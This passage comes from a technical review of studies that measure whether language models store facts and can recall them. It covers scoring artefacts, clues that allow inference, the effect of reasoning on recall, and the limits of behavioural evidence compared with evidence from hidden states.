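"Thinking" means any reasoning the model writes before its answer. In models trained to reason this way, such as GPT-5, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. The table implies recovery rates of 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemma3-27B, which used ordinary chain-of-thought prompts.

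The gap between encoding and recall results partly from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four others. If a model passed each of the six questions with a probability of 90%, independently, 99% of the facts would count as encoded (1 − 0.1²) but only 66% as known (0.9⁴), even though it did equally well on both kinds of question. GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%.

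The same effect can exaggerate the difference between popular and rare facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, the share of facts encoded fell from 99.5% for the most visited Wikipedia pages to 94.5% for the least visited. The share of encoded facts it could recall directly fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble accessing them. Under the same assumption of independence, pass rates on every question of 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would give almost exactly these recall figures, while encoding would fall by only one percentage point. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this doesn't rule out a real gap. Comparing average pass rates on the two kinds of question would be fairer than comparing the two labels.

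The difference between directions is harder to dismiss, because each direction has two questions and the same rule for passing. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. In larger models, only 15–30% of errors were failures in both directions, so such a model could still answer in one direction for most of the facts it "didn't know". KScope uses only one question per fact, so it could classify many of these facts as consistent correct.

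Calderon and colleagues also tested whether phrasing had an effect and found no significant difference in 104 comparisons. But they compared total pass rates, which can hide changes on individual questions, as Faghih and colleagues found.

### Stored facts or inferences from clues

The passage about Love and Money contains clues to the missing name, such as the band's city, its genre and the other members. To limit inference from these clues, Calderon and colleagues used language models to select facts that were hard to guess from the passage. Their final checks kept 36% of the candidates. They also turned off thinking in the encoding tests, so that a model couldn't write out a chain of deductions.

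Neither step excludes inference completely. A language model may judge a name hard to guess even though other models often guess it, and a model can combine clues without writing anything down. A better check would use passages of the same kind about events after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised those facts, so its success rate would show how often the passage alone is enough. If it completed 10% of the new passages and 95% of the old ones, that would still be strong evidence that it had stored most of the old facts, but weak evidence that it had stored any particular fact that looked easy to infer.

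The passage test can also miss a stored fact. A model might recall the bassist when asked about the band's early recordings but not when given the opening of its Wikipedia page. This might explain why models knew a few facts only with thinking, even though they had apparently not encoded them.

In the multiple-choice tests, models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions and had trouble only with producing the answer. But some of the reverse lists may be easier. In their example, the question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again", which a model can reject without knowing anything about Paterson.

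### What reasoning adds to an answer

KScope prompts the model to reason briefly, so its statuses already include some facts the model can't recall directly, and may also include answers it worked out from other facts. Most WikiProfile questions need no chain of deductions, and Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. Their best evidence is that thinking helped much more with encoded facts. This doesn't rule out inference, because a model that has stored a fact has probably also stored related facts that it could infer the answer from.

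*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning helps three models that can answer with it on or off. It measured the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised this probability for all three models on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on one of the sets. More varied guessing can also raise this probability, but reasoning increased the share of single answers that were correct too.

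They then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation. On the first set, repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

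Related facts also helped. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. In one case, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but could after seeing a list of the first nine. The list may have helped the model retrieve a stored name, but it also excluded nine wrong answers, so it is hard to call this purely recall or purely inference.

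Answers were wrong more often when the reasoning contained false facts. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different responses to the same question.

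A status based on chain-of-thought answers can therefore be wrong about recall in either direction. A model may consistently give a correct answer that it can reach only through intermediate facts, or it may seem conflicted about a fact it can recall directly because its reasoning goes wrong in some samples. Calderon and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting made Gemma3 models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight samples, but less likely to answer correctly consistently. The Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models in the original KScope study also reasoned only because they were prompted to, so some of their conflicts may have come from the reasoning.

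A tester can check whether the model needs written reasoning to reach an answer by collecting a second set of answers without it. If the status is consistent correct in both sets, the model doesn't need the written steps. If it is consistent correct only with reasoning, the tester can check whether the steps mention related facts or derive the answer.

A model that can't recall a fact even when it reasons may still be able to recall it if it reasons better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models didn't reason as well as they could about factual questions by default, and that further training can improve their access to stored facts. The way GPT-5 reasoned may therefore partly explain why it could not recall, even with thinking, the 12.2% of facts that were encoded but inaccessible.

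### What answers and hidden states can each establish

Only behavioural evidence can show what answers a user will get. A model that names the right company in 95 of 100 answers can state it, even if a classifier ranks that company low. If a model never names the company in 1,000 answers, a high classifier score helps users only if someone builds a system that uses the score.

Internal evidence is most useful when the correct answer is missing or rare in the model's responses. It can suggest that the model has the information but fails to produce the answer, and it doesn't require giving the model a passage full of clues. Output probabilities are a sensible intermediate step because they are easier to use than a classifier and don't need labelled examples, from which a classifier could learn shortcuts.

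| Evidence | What success supports | What else could explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, sampled many times | The model can state the answer under these conditions | A common guess or an inference from a name |
| Question with the original passage | The model has stored the fact in some form | The passage contains enough clues |
| Output probabilities of candidate answers | The model's output favours the right answer, even if it rarely writes it | Familiar names score higher |
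| Classifier on hidden states | The hidden states contain information about which answer is right | The classifier learned what correct answers look like |

In all four rows, failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because another wording, passage or classifier might succeed. Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. For example, if a model can complete the passage about a bus, and a classifier also ranks the bus's manufacturer first without seeing the passage, clues in the passage can't explain both results.

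To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answers change. They could alter the hidden state in the direction that the classifier associates with correct answers and check whether the model starts to answer "Volvo". Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this kind of experiment, so their results show only a correlation between hidden states and correct answers.

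*LUMOS* (2026) criticises both approaches for rarely checking the model's training data. If that data is public, a tester could search it for each fact. The tester could then estimate how often a method mistakes inferred facts for stored ones by counting the facts it reports as stored that never appear in the data. The search has to cover paraphrases and other languages, because a text can state a fact without using any of the words in the question.
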